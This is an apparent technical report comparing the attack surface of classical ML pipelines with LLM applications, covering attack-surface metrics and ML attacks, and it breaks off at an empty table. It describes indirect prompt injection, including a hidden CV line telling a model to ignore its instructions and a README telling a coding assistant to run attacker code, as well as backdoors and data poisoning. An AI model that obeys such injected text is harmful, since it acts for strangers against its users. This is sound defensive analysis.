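# Measuring the attack surface of LLM applications compared with classical machine-learning pipelines

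## What is an attack surface, and what parts do the two kinds of system have?

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of parts that an attacker can use to attack it by sending data in or getting data out. Examples include a login form, an open network port, and a shared folder that outsiders can write to. Security engineers mostly use the idea to make comparisons. For example, if a new version of a program listens on fewer ports than the old one, an attacker has fewer places to start. Since 2003, engineers have also tried to express the attack surface as a number.

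They developed those measurements for operating systems, web servers and similar software. This report compares two kinds of system built on machine learning (ML). A classical ML pipeline trains a model on collected data for one fixed prediction task, such as spotting fraudulent payments, and serves predictions in a fixed format. An LLM application is software built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by continuing the text it receives. It can usually look up documents, operate other programs or keep notes. When the model chooses its own actions, the application is called an agent.

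### What belongs to the surface

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This definition is too loose for counting because it leaves "point" undefined. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines the surface more strictly, as three sets of resources: the system's entry and exit points, its channels, and its untrusted data items.

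An entry point is a function or interface through which data enters the system from outside. A function qualifies if an outsider calls it and passes it data, if it reads stored data from outside the system, or if it calls another system and receives a result. The last case is easy to overlook because the program itself starts the exchange. Manadhata and Wing also count indirect entry points, which are internal functions that receive outside data through other functions. When a web server's login function passes a password to a function in an authentication module, the login function is a direct entry point and the module's function is an indirect one.

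An exit point is a function or interface through which data leaves the system, including a function that writes a log file. An outward route is an exit point through which data can reach someone outside the organisation.

A channel is the means by which an outsider connects to the system. Manadhata and Wing were thinking of channels such as network sockets, but for an LLM application the term must also cover an inbox or a web page that the system reads. An untrusted data item is stored data, such as a file or database record, that both the system and an attacker can read or write. An attacker can write to it days before the system reads it. With email, the inbox is the channel, the stored message is the untrusted data item, and the function that reads the message is the entry point.

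A system's attack surface depends on where one draws the line around the system and whom one trusts on either side. A trust boundary is a line in a system's design where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust. Engineers draw it as a dotted line on a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* guidance includes examples such as firewalls, connections to third-party services, and parts of a system that only administrators can use.

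The term "trust boundary" has never been used very consistently. Adam Shostack, who writes and teaches on threat modelling, looked into its history in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He found a proper definition in a 2003 programming manual, then a 2004 book that preferred "privilege boundaries". In another post on the blog, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, he observes that people use "boundary" for a location in the design, the policy that should hold there, and the mechanism that enforces the policy. The designer of a system built on a language model can choose the location and write the policy, and still have no mechanism that reliably enforces it.

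### Vulnerability, threat and risk

An attack surface is different from a vulnerability, a threat or a risk, although people often use the term loosely to mean how insecure a system is. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* gives standard definitions of the other three terms. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone or something could exploit. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. Risk is typically a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

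If a fraud-detection model learns every night from merchants' reports of disputed payments, the function that reads those reports is part of its attack surface. If nobody checks whether the disputes are genuine, that is a vulnerability. The threat is that dishonest merchants will file false reports to teach the model to approve their fraudulent payments. Stating the risk requires estimating how likely such a scheme is and how much money it would cost.

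A system can have a large attack surface and few vulnerabilities, or the reverse, as Manadhata and Wing say explicitly. They still recommend a smaller surface, because software will ship with undiscovered flaws, and a smaller surface makes those flaws harder to exploit and less damaging. Their model leaves out the attacker's skill and resources, whereas NIST's guide bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. An attack surface is therefore a property of a design and does not give the probability of an attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also separates the surface from attacker capability for LLM systems.

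### A classical pipeline: the fraud classifier

NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In practice the work runs through four steps:

1. The operator collects data. For supervised learning, the most familiar case, each example carries a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud".
2. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The operator then usually tests the model on examples that it has not seen.
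3. The operator stores the finished model as a file.
4. A server loads the file and returns a prediction for each new case.

Many pipelines repeat the cycle as fresh data comes in, and many start from a component that someone else has already trained.

The fraud classifier is an invented example of such a pipeline. A payment company runs it to score transactions for merchants. The classifier has five methods.

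| Method of the fraud classifier | Data goes | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Receives scoring requests | in | logged-in merchants |
| Returns a score | out | the merchant who asked |
| Reads dispute reports for nightly retraining | in | merchants, who write the reports |
| Loads a pretrained component from a public registry | in | whoever publishes or alters the component |
| Reads the model file | in | administrators, who alone can change it |

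The model file is on the list because the system reads it from storage, even though an attacker would first need administrator rights to tamper with it. Manadhata and Wing's metric accounts for differences in the access required by weighting each resource.

A scoring request has fixed fields, such as an amount, a country and a time. A merchant can put false values in those fields and may get a wrong score. But unless the surrounding code has a bug, the merchant cannot use the request to make the classifier do anything other than return a score.

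### An LLM application: the email assistant

An LLM application has a training stage too, but a different company has often carried it out, and the builder of the application buys access to the finished model. Most of the parts that matter here come into play while the application is running. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the system plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates its state. In more detail:

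1. The application assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives at one step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, retrieved documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls.
2. It sends the context to the model, which replies with text. The text may be an answer for the user or a request to use a tool with certain inputs.
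3. If the model has requested a tool, ordinary program code runs it. The model itself only ever writes text.
4. The application adds the result to the context, and may write something to memory for later sessions.
5. The cycle repeats until the task is done, the budget runs out or the model refuses to go on.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer a supplier's question about an invoice. The model requests a search of the inbox, and the code adds the matching messages to the context. The model then requests the contract, reads it, drafts a reply and requests that the code send it. The model chooses each step after reading the text in its context, including text the supplier wrote, instead of following a sequence programmed in advance.

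Retrieval is the usual way to bring documents in. A program converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then searches an indexed collection for passages with similar embeddings and adds them to the context. Unless the builder adds a check, the program does not check who wrote a passage or whether the user has permission to see it.

Tools can sit inside the application or on a tool server, which is a program that offers tools to a model. The common standard for connecting to a tool server is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). Under the July 2026 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the application acts as a host and creates a separate client for each server. The host controls permissions and user consent, and combines the context from its clients. A server can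 supply data, prompt templates and tools, which the specification defines as functions for the model to execute. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that may enter the context, and receives any inputs the model sends with a call.

The second invented example, the email assistant, has eight methods. An office worker uses it to deal with correspondence.

| Method of the email assistant | Data goes | Who is on the other side |
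|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's chat | in (the answer returns to the user) | the user |
| Reads the inbox | in | anyone who sends the user an email |
| Reads the calendar, without being able to change it | in | anyone whose invitation appears there |
| Retrieves shared documents | in | staff, and logged-in contractors, who can add documents |
| Fetches web pages | in and out | anyone who runs a website |
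| Sends email | out | any address |
| Reads and writes memory | in and out | the assistant itself, in an earlier or later session |
| Calls one third-party tool server | in and out | the company that runs the server |

Fetching a web page can leak data, because the assistant has to send the page's address, and an address can contain data. NIST's taxonomy cites an attack in which a model leaked a user's uploaded data by requesting an address that the attacker controlled. The email assistant can therefore send data out through email, web requests and the tool server. Outsiders don't write to its memory directly, but a stranger can influence what it contains if the assistant saves a note based on the stranger's email.

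Dehghantanha singles out two trust boundaries in such systems. Outside content crosses the first when it enters the context, and the model's output crosses the second when code acts on it. At the second boundary, Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output the application must check before running anything.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, and the user is often the victim. For the email assistant, the simplest case would be a stranger's message telling the assistant to forward certain emails to an outside address.

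In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds a line to the CV, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. In Dehghantanha's higher-stakes example, a coding assistant downloads a public project whose README file contains an instruction to fetch and run a program from the attacker's site, and the assistant has a tool that can do this.

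Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" only for getting a model to break its safety policies, though many writers treat it as the same thing as prompt injection. Prompt injection is broader. For example, an injected prompt might make a model forward an email, which breaks no safety policy as such but is harmful because the wrong person gave the order.

NIST traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. It likens this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C thinks the comparison is misleading, because programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text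 so far. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C doubts that such measures will ever reduce the chance to zero. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its own powers for them.

If that is right, surface and vulnerability are harder to separate in an LLM application than in ordinary software. A programmer can fix the bug behind a web form and leave the form in place. In the email assistant, every entry point that feeds outside text into the context exposes the same known weakness, which the builder can reduce but not remove. The damage depends on what the model can do next, so a hidden sentence that is a nuisance in a chatbot without tools is a serious matter in an assistant that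 can send email.

The fraud classifier has five methods and the email assistant has eight. These counts are of little use alone because they treat every method equally, though the five include a file that only administrators can change and the eight include a reader for any page on the web. Weighting the methods might help, but Manadhata and Wing used their metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of Windows or two file-transfer servers, and left other uses to future work. A fraud classifier and an email assistant are not similar in that sense, so it remains unclear whether their exposures can be measured numerically and, if so, whether the numbers can be compared.

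## How is the attack surface of ordinary software measured, and do the measurements predict attacks?

Michael Howard of Microsoft published the first numerical measure of an attack surface, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) for Windows, in February 2003. He listed 17 Windows features that were likely openings for attackers, which he called attack vectors. They included open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and files that any user could change. He gave each vector a weight, counted its instances on a running copy of Windows, and added up the weighted counts. Later researchers replaced his list with a formal definition, but most kept the weighted sum.

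### The Relative Attack Surface Quotient

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more vectors for scripting systems that let a web page or an email run code on the reader's computer. The weights came from expert judgement. An open socket counts 1.0, while a named pipe, which outsiders generally cannot reach over the internet, counts 0.8. An installed service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service that does both counts 2.1, as much as three ordinary user accounts at 0.7 each.

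A default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored far lower than its predecessors. Turning on Microsoft's web server, IIS, raised its score only slightly, but raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 much more. Howard and colleagues also followed Microsoft's checklists for securing IIS, which tell administrators to disable services, remove accounts and tighten file permissions. This lowered the score of Windows NT 4.0 with IIS from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1.

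These scores matched what users had seen. The Code Red and Nimda worms had put NT 4.0 machines with IIS at far greater risk than machines without it, and Code Red did not affect systems that followed the checklists. But this is a weak test, because the measure already contained much of the history it was compared with. According to Manadhata and Wing, its vectors came from the history of attacks on Windows and its weights from its creators' knowledge of the system.

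Howard and colleagues meant the quotient only for comparisons, ideally between versions of one system. They assume that both systems run in the same environment and face the same threat model, so that any difference in the scores comes from the software. Two versions of Windows come close to meeting these assumptions, but they call comparing Windows with Linux "a big mistake" because the list of vectors and the threats would both differ.

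Howard and colleagues were also wary of the total itself, because adding sockets to user accounts mixes units. Two systems can get the same total but be exposed in quite different ways if the first has many instances of one vector and none of another, and the second has the reverse. The researchers therefore preferred to compare systems vector by vector, for example by noting that one version starts fewer services by default. A low score also describes only one configuration, and the owner can raise it by switching features on.

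Another weakness is that the sum treats its parts as independent. A socket counts as 1.0 whether the service behind it runs as an administrator or an ordinary user, although an attacker gains much more from a service that runs as an administrator.

Manadhata and Wing applied Howard's method to four versions of Linux, three from Red Hat and one from Debian. Howard had given no rule for finding attack vectors, so they grouped features found in public vulnerability bulletins into 14 vectors. They also found no systematic way to set weights, so they weighted all the vectors equally. The counts agreed with Debian's reputation for better security. But the method is hard for others to repeat because it needs an expert to identify and weight the vectors.

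### The Manadhata-Wing metric

Their replacement starts from the points where data enters and leaves a system, so nobody has to list vectors. It includes indirect entry points as well as direct ones. If outside data passes along a chain of methods (functions in the program), every method in the chain counts, however long the chain is.

Exit points are defined the same way, but for data leaving the system. A direct exit point returns data to an outside caller, writes to stored data, or passes data to another system. An indirect exit point passes data to a method that sends it out, either itself or through other methods.

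Manadhata and Wing represent a system's attack surface as a triple of sets, ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩. *M* contains the entry and exit points, *C* the channels, and *I* the untrusted data items. One system has a larger attack surface than another if each of its three sets contains the other system's corresponding set and at least one of them has additional elements.

Manadhata and Wing prove that, all else being equal, the system with the larger attack surface has more potential attacks. They define a potential attack as any sequence of actions that includes at least one input to the system or output from it, so an additional entry point adds at least one potential attack and removes none. The result covers only which attacks are possible, not how often they would succeed. It also applies only when one surface contains the other, which can happen when developers add features to an old version but is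 rare for two programs written separately.

To compare separately written programs, the authors need numbers. They weight each resource by its damage-effort ratio, the harm an attacker could do by using it divided by the work of getting access to it. In practice they estimate each part from one attribute of the resource:

- For a method, the ratio is the value of its privilege divided by the value of the access rights needed to call it. An attacker who takes over a method running as root, the all-powerful account on Unix systems, gains root's powers.
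- For a channel, it is the value of the protocol divided by the value of the access rights. Some protocols carry raw bytes and others restrict what a sender can transmit.
- For an untrusted data item, it is the value of the data type divided by the value of the access rights. A file can contain executable code, for example, while an entry in the Windows registry cannot.

The measurement is again a triple, made of the three sums:

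⟨Σ der(*m*) over all *m* in *M*, Σ der(*c*) over all *c* in *C*, Σ der(*d*) over all *d* in *I*⟩

Here "der" stands for the damage-effort ratio. The estimate covers only technical damage, though an analyst could also include business losses, such as stolen money, within the same framework.

Manadhata and Wing liken the sum to a risk calculation, which multiplies the probability of each event by its consequence. Here the probability is the chance that a method has an exploitable flaw. Since nobody can estimate that reliably, they set it to 1 for every method, and do the same for channels and data items, which they describe as conservative. A method that parses complicated files therefore counts the same as one that reads a single number, if the two have the same privilege and access rights.

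The sum can also mislead when a few resources are much more dangerous than the rest. Manadhata and Wing compare a system that has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, to a system that has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first has the larger measurement, but most people would consider it safer. Manadhata and Wing respond that similar systems have comparable resources with comparable ratios, so they do not expect such extremes in practice. The systems being compared must therefore be similar for the sum to be reliable, as well as for its interpretation.

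### Measuring two mail servers

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, tried the metric on two open-source IMAP servers, Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 and Cyrus 2.2.10. The IMAP protocol lets a mail program read messages stored on a server. Each server had more than 30,000 lines of relevant C code.

The researchers first listed the C library functions that a program must call to receive or send data. Any method that calls one of them is a direct entry or exit point. They then marked where the code changes the program's privilege and where it checks the user's identity. They used these marks and a tool that maps which methods call which others to work out the privilege of each entry and exit point and the access rights needed to reach it. A method that can run at several levels counts once for each combination of privilege and access rights. They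 found channels and files by running the servers and watching what the programs opened.

They had no tool for tracing data through chains of methods, so they found only some of the indirect entry points and none of the indirect exit points. Their totals are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

Next they assigned values to privileges and access rights. Among privileges, root gets 5, the special account "cyrus" gets 4 because it can read every user's mail, and an authenticated user gets 3. For access rights, an administrator gets 4, an authenticated user 3, and an anonymous or unauthenticated user 1. The values are supposed to be proportional, so a privilege that lets an attacker do three times as much damage as another should get three times the value. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective. The table applies these values to their counts.

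| Server | Privilege of the methods | Access rights needed | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | unauthenticated | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Courier | root | authenticated | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | authenticated user | authenticated | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | unauthenticated | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | anonymous | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
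| Cyrus | cyrus | authenticated | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | administrator | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |

Courier and Cyrus each open two channels to the network, one ordinary and one encrypted, and Cyrus opens a third for users' mail filters. Each of these remote channels counts 1. Each server also has one local channel, which counts 1/4 because an attacker would first need an account on the machine. The channel totals are 2.25 for Courier and 3.25 for Cyrus.

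All the untrusted data items are files, and each file counts once for reading and once for writing. Each count is divided by 5 if only root has access, by 4 for cyrus, by 3 for authenticated users and by 1 for everybody. After this division, Courier's 74 root, 13 authenticated and 53 open items add up to 72.13, and Cyrus's 50 root, 26 cyrus and 50 open items add up to 66.50.

The published attack surface measurements for methods, channels and data, in that order, are ⟨522.00, 2.25, 72.13⟩ for Courier and ⟨383.60, 3.25, 66.50⟩ for Cyrus. Cyrus has the smaller surface in methods and data, and Courier in channels. Manadhata and colleagues do not combine the three numbers into one score. An administrator who worries most about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine should choose Cyrus for its lower methods number, while one who wants few open connections should choose Courier.

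Courier's published total of 522.00 does not follow from the counts. Its contributions in the table add up to 473.67, even though the published formula uses the same counts and weights. The paper's discussion also gives Courier 239 entry and exit points, while the table gives 229. Either the total or one of the counts must be wrong. If the total is 473.67, Courier still has a larger method total than Cyrus, but its lead shrinks from about 138 to 90. The decimal places mean little when the error is about a tenth of the total.

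### How much depends on the weights

The same researchers measured two file-transfer (FTP) servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. Their published method totals are 312.99 for ProFTPD and 392.33 for Wu-FTPD. ProFTPD's counts give 322.00, another small error that also leaves the order unchanged, so ProFTPD still appears safer in its methods.

Manadhata and colleagues then tested how far this result depended on the values they had chosen. They kept the order of the privilege levels but varied the step between neighbouring levels from 1 to 20, and did the same for access rights. With a privilege step of 2 and an access step of 17, ProFTPD scores 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege step of 17 and an access step of 6, the same code scores 1785.3 for ProFTPD and 1672.1 for Wu-FTPD, so Wu-FTPD appears safer.

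This is because the two programs use privileges differently. Wu-FTPD has more methods that strangers can reach, but many of them run with the lowest privilege. Many of ProFTPD's methods run under a special account that can read all the files on the server. Wu-FTPD scores worse if the gap between the values assigned to privilege levels is small, because the number of methods then decides the result, while ProFTPD scores worse if the gap is large, because the special account then counts heavily. For gaps in between, the order depends on the access rights.

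Changing the weights hardly ever changes the order of the two mail servers, because Courier has many more entry and exit points than Cyrus. The metric is therefore most stable when a plain count would have given the same answer. Weights would be most useful when two systems have similar counts, but then the result can depend on which weights the analyst chose.

Manadhata and colleagues recommend a medium step for privilege, which in the FTP comparison means 3 to 14, and a medium or high step for access rights. They want both attributes to influence the result, which is reasonable but does not show which values correspond to real damage and effort. Their case studies used a privilege step of 1, below the recommended range. Even within the recommended ranges, the ranking of the two FTP servers depends on the values chosen. With their counts and a privilege step of 8, ProFTPD scores higher than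 Wu-FTPD at an access step of 5 (957 to 948) but lower at an access step of 10 (900 to 929).

### What the validation supports

Manadhata and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the method by surveying 20 experienced Linux administrators, 15 of whom worked at universities. Of the 20, 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right dimensions of an attack surface, and 85% said the same of data. 70% agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, while 20% disagreed.

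The administrators also mostly accepted privilege as a sign of damage and access rights as a sign of effort. They were much less sure about a channel's protocol and a data item's type. In each case 45% agreed, and the result was not statistically significant. Those who disagreed argued that the damage depends on the method that processes the data, regardless of the route the data took. The authors concluded that it might be better to give all channels and data items the same damage value. A survey of this kind shows that practitioners find the assumptions plausible, but it is not evidence about what attackers do.

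The second check used 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Some bulletins described several vulnerabilities or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows, so they yielded 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a method that an attacker would use, 170 mentioned a channel and 108 a data item. This supports the choice of the three dimensions, at least for Windows.

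They then used a regression to test whether the attributes explained the severity rating Microsoft had given each vulnerability. Higher privilege went with higher severity (coefficient 0.948), and more demanding access rights went with lower severity (−0.584). Both results were highly significant. More demanding access rights also went with lower severity for channels and data items.

The test is only partly independent, because Microsoft based its ratings on the impact of an exploit and the difficulty of carrying it out, which are closely related to damage and effort. The regression therefore shows that privilege and access rights correlate with an expert's view of how serious a known vulnerability is. It cannot show whether resources with high ratios attract more attacks, because the data excluded resources with no reported vulnerabilities.

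Manadhata and colleagues say they validated the steps of their method but none of the specific measurements. They left the comparison with real attacks to future work and offered anecdotes. ProFTPD's developers had worked on Wu-FTPD and set out to build a more secure server, and that aim fits the published ranking. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, which the worm did not affect. Sasser is good evidence that restricting access to an entry point can stop an attack, but it doesn't show whether systems with higher attack surface totals suffer more attacks.

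In their 2011 chapter, Manadhata and Wing report that most of the vulnerability patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD reduced the measured attack surface. They also worked with SAP to measure three versions of one of its core components, and the results agreed with how secure people believed each version to be. These findings link the metric to vulnerabilities that developers removed and to perceived security, but neither study compares the measurements with a record of attacks.

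### Later tests on ordinary software

Later researchers mostly asked instead whether a large program's attack surface helps to find its vulnerable code. Munaiah and Meneely, in *Beyond the Attack Surface* (2016), argued that counting entry points is not enough, because a change deep inside a program can connect two parts that used to be separate. They used the call graph, a map of which functions call which others, to compute two measures for each function.

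The first, proximity, is the average length of the shortest paths from the function to the entry points it can reach. They also computed it for exit points and for functions that make dangerous system calls. The second, risky walk, simulates an attacker who tries inputs and sees where they lead. The walk is most likely to start at an entry or exit point, and it moves at random along calls and returns, with some moves more likely than others. At each step, the attacker may give up and start again. A function scores highly if the walk visits it often. The calculation is PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages.

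Munaiah and Meneely tested both measures on 16 releases of FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and seven releases of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They counted a function as vulnerable if developers later fixed it because of a vulnerability. Vulnerable functions tended to be closer to the attack surface in 15 of the 16 FFmpeg releases and in every Wireshark release. The risky walk also visited them more often, though the difference was mostly small at the function level.

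The measures were much less effective for finding vulnerable functions. On average, developers had fixed a vulnerability in only 0.67% of FFmpeg's functions, which makes vulnerable functions hard to predict. The researchers compared a model that included their measures with a baseline that used only code length and the number of calls. In FFmpeg, with the measures, the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable rose from 1.1% to 1.6%, but the share of vulnerable functions that the model caught fell from 72% to 55%. In Wireshark, both shares rose, from 2.5% to 3.3% and from 53% to 60% respectively. A reviewer using the FFmpeg model with the measures would still read about 64 functions for each vulnerable one. When the predictions were for whole files, roughly one in nine flagged files was vulnerable in FFmpeg and one in five in Wireshark, but each file contains much more code to read.

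The results suggest that being near the attack surface matters but explains only a small part of where vulnerabilities are found. Some of the association may come from how people search, because anyone who looks for flaws by trying different inputs examines the code near those inputs first and is more likely to find flaws there.

Crash reports offer an easier way to find exposed code. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015), in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, used stack traces, which list the functions that were active when a program crashed. The idea is that if users' activity can put code under stress, an attacker may be able to do the same. In a trial on the Firefox browser, this approach picked out 8.4% of the files, which contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities.

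*Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, a follow-up by Theisen and Williams, used nine million crashes each from Windows 8 and Windows 8.1. Vulnerabilities were more likely near the edge of the software, which fits the call-graph results. The measured surface also changed over time, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a fixed property of a design, since crash data also depend on what users did. The method also needs many users before it produces results, whereas an analyst can apply the Manadhata-Wing metric before release.

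These studies use "attack surface" in different senses, and the wider literature is even less consistent. *Attack Surface Definitions* (2018), a systematic review, found that 71% of the papers that used the phrase neither defined it nor cited a definition. The reviewers sorted the definitions they found into six themes. In a poster about the review, Theisen, Munaiah and Williams list meanings as different as paths through a system, lists of features, and exposed vulnerabilities. Two papers that report a smaller attack surface may therefore have measured unrelated things. The poster recommends the definition from Howard, Pincus and Wing, and asks writers to state which measure they used. The full review instead advises practitioners to choose the definition that suits their domain.

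*Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (2025) keeps the damage-effort ratio but applies it to weaknesses found by an automated code checker. Damage is a value for the type of harm multiplied by a value for severity. In the paper's example, a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, gets 4 for reading data and 7 for changing it. Multiplying the sum of 11 by a severity of 7 gives a damage value of 77. Effort is calculated from up to five related public vulnerability records, based on how complicated each exploit is and whether it requires a login. With an effort of 28, which the paper uses in another example, the flaw would add 77/28, or 2.75, to the score.

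The method adds up these contributions and divides the sum by 300, the highest value a single flaw can have. The sum has no cap, so a program with one worst-case flaw would score 1 and a program with two different ones would score 2, although the paper describes the score as between 0 and 1. The method also counts each type of weakness only once, however often it occurs. This may help explain why Apache IoTDB, a database with about 356,000 lines of code and more than 340 detected issues, scored 0.021, while a 250-line test program with deliberately planted flaws scored 0.04.

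Tests of this score gave mixed results. The program with planted flaws scored higher than a repaired copy, as it should. But a program with weaknesses from a published list of the most dangerous ones scored lower than a program with weaknesses from outside the list, contrary to expectation. Scores were also expected to rise with technical debt, the estimated cost of cleaning up the code, but showed no clear relationship to it. Two real libraries, Log4j and Jadx, received nearly equal scores, but the paper's link to the Log4j source code leads to a different library, SLF4J. More fundamentally, although this score shares its name and formula with Manadhata and Wing's, it measures known weaknesses in code, whereas they wanted to measure exposure whether or not anyone had found a weakness yet.

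### Conditions for using the metric on other systems

*Network Attack Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended attack surface measurement from single programs to whole networks, to evaluate their resilience against zero-day attacks, which use flaws that defenders do not yet know about. This required new models for combining the surfaces of different resources, and shortcuts to reduce the work of measuring each one. Adapting the measurement to machine-learning systems would also need new rules, and experience with ordinary software suggests several conditions for them.

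The systems being compared should do similar work in the same environment and face the same attackers, as two releases of an email assistant could. The analyst also needs a rule for finding the resources, so that someone else applying it would get the same result. For C programs, the list of library functions provided one. Without such a rule, the measurement depends on an expert's list, as it did with Howard's method.

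The weights depend on stronger assumptions. The analyst must be able to order privileges by the damage they allow, and access rights by the effort they require, from the design alone. No single resource should be so much more dangerous than the others that summing them hides it. The numerical values are still a matter of judgement, so the analyst should try several sets and withdraw the ranking if it changes. It is also safer to report methods, channels and data separately, because a combined total would need another set of weights to determine how many open connections count as much as one method running as root.

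The studies of ordinary software did not collect the evidence needed to show that attack surface measurements predict attacks. Researchers would have to record which entry points attackers used on a group of comparable systems, and which they could have used but did not.

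## Where can an attacker reach a classical machine-learning pipeline?

An attacker can reach a classical pipeline during training, through the data and components that go into the model, or after deployment, through the requests the model receives and the predictions it returns. Ordinary software has no equivalent of the training stage. Mauri and Damiani (2022) point out in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* that attackers can manipulate training data well before deployment, often at a supplier outside the operator's control.

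### Attacks on training

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something false. In the fraud classifier, the entry point is the function that reads dispute reports, and the attacker needs only a merchant account. The reports supply labels as well as data. In some other pipelines the operator assigns the labels, so the attacker can choose only the examples. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), calls poisoning without control of the labels clean-label poisoning.

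Some attackers want to ruin a model's predictions in general, which operators can usually detect because the model's measured accuracy falls. A merchant who only wants their own fraudulent payments approved would try to change just a few predictions. Vassilev and colleagues describe such targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), adds that a system is often more exposed to poisoning if it keeps learning from new data, as the fraud classifier does every night.

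A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's chosen trigger. In the first published attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers wanted. An attacker could publish a backdoored component in the registry that the fraud classifier uses, then submit payments with a particular unusual amount as the trigger. The attacker needs access to the pipeline twice, first to plant the backdoor and then to use it. The company's own training might remove the backdoor, but researchers have designed backdoors that survive further training of a model's last few layers.

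To tamper with the finished model file, an attacker needs administrator rights or a flaw that grants them. The attacker can then change the model's parameters or, in some file formats, add code that runs when the server loads the file. A pretrained component from a registry can also contain such code. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), lists code injection as a separate type of attack and notes that the NIST taxonomy omits it.

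### Attacks on the deployed model

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model makes a wrong prediction. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which changes will work. Without that knowledge, the attacker usually has to send inputs and learn from the outputs, which requires access to both the entry point for scoring requests and the exit point that returns the score.

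Papernot and colleagues describe how an attacker can use a model's answers to train a substitute model and design adversarial examples against the substitute. The original model also misclassifies many of these examples, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers using this method made a model hosted by MetaMind misclassify 84.24% of their adversarial examples, and a simpler model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96%.

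In model extraction, the attacker copies the model itself. For some models this is simple algebra. Suppose the fraud classifier were a logistic regression, which calculates the probability *p* of fraud from a list of features **x** using weights **w** and a constant *b*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w** · **x** + *b*

If the attacker knows **x** and receives an exact *p*, each request gives one linear equation. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable requests reveal the whole model. The method fails if the service returns only "approve" or "decline".

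An attacker can also use the model's answers to learn about its training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Researchers did this by training imitation models on known data to learn how a model's answers differ for records in its training set. Other attacks recover properties of the whole training set or reconstruct parts of records. In one case, researchers used a model that recommends drug doses to recover patients' genetic information, but they also knew each patient's stable dose. Papernot and colleagues consider it unclear whether the information came from the model or from the link between dose and genes.

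| Attack | Entry or exit points in the fraud classifier | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | reads dispute reports | merchant account |
| Backdoored component | loads the component, then receives a request with the trigger | publishing in the registry or altering it, then a merchant account |
| Tampered model file | reads the model file | administrator rights |
| Evasion | receives requests, and usually returns scores | merchant account |
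| Model extraction | receives requests and returns scores | merchant account |
| Inference about training data | receives requests and returns scores | merchant account |

### What the threat models count

Published threat models cover much the same attacks but count different things.

| Threat model | Unit of counting | Total |
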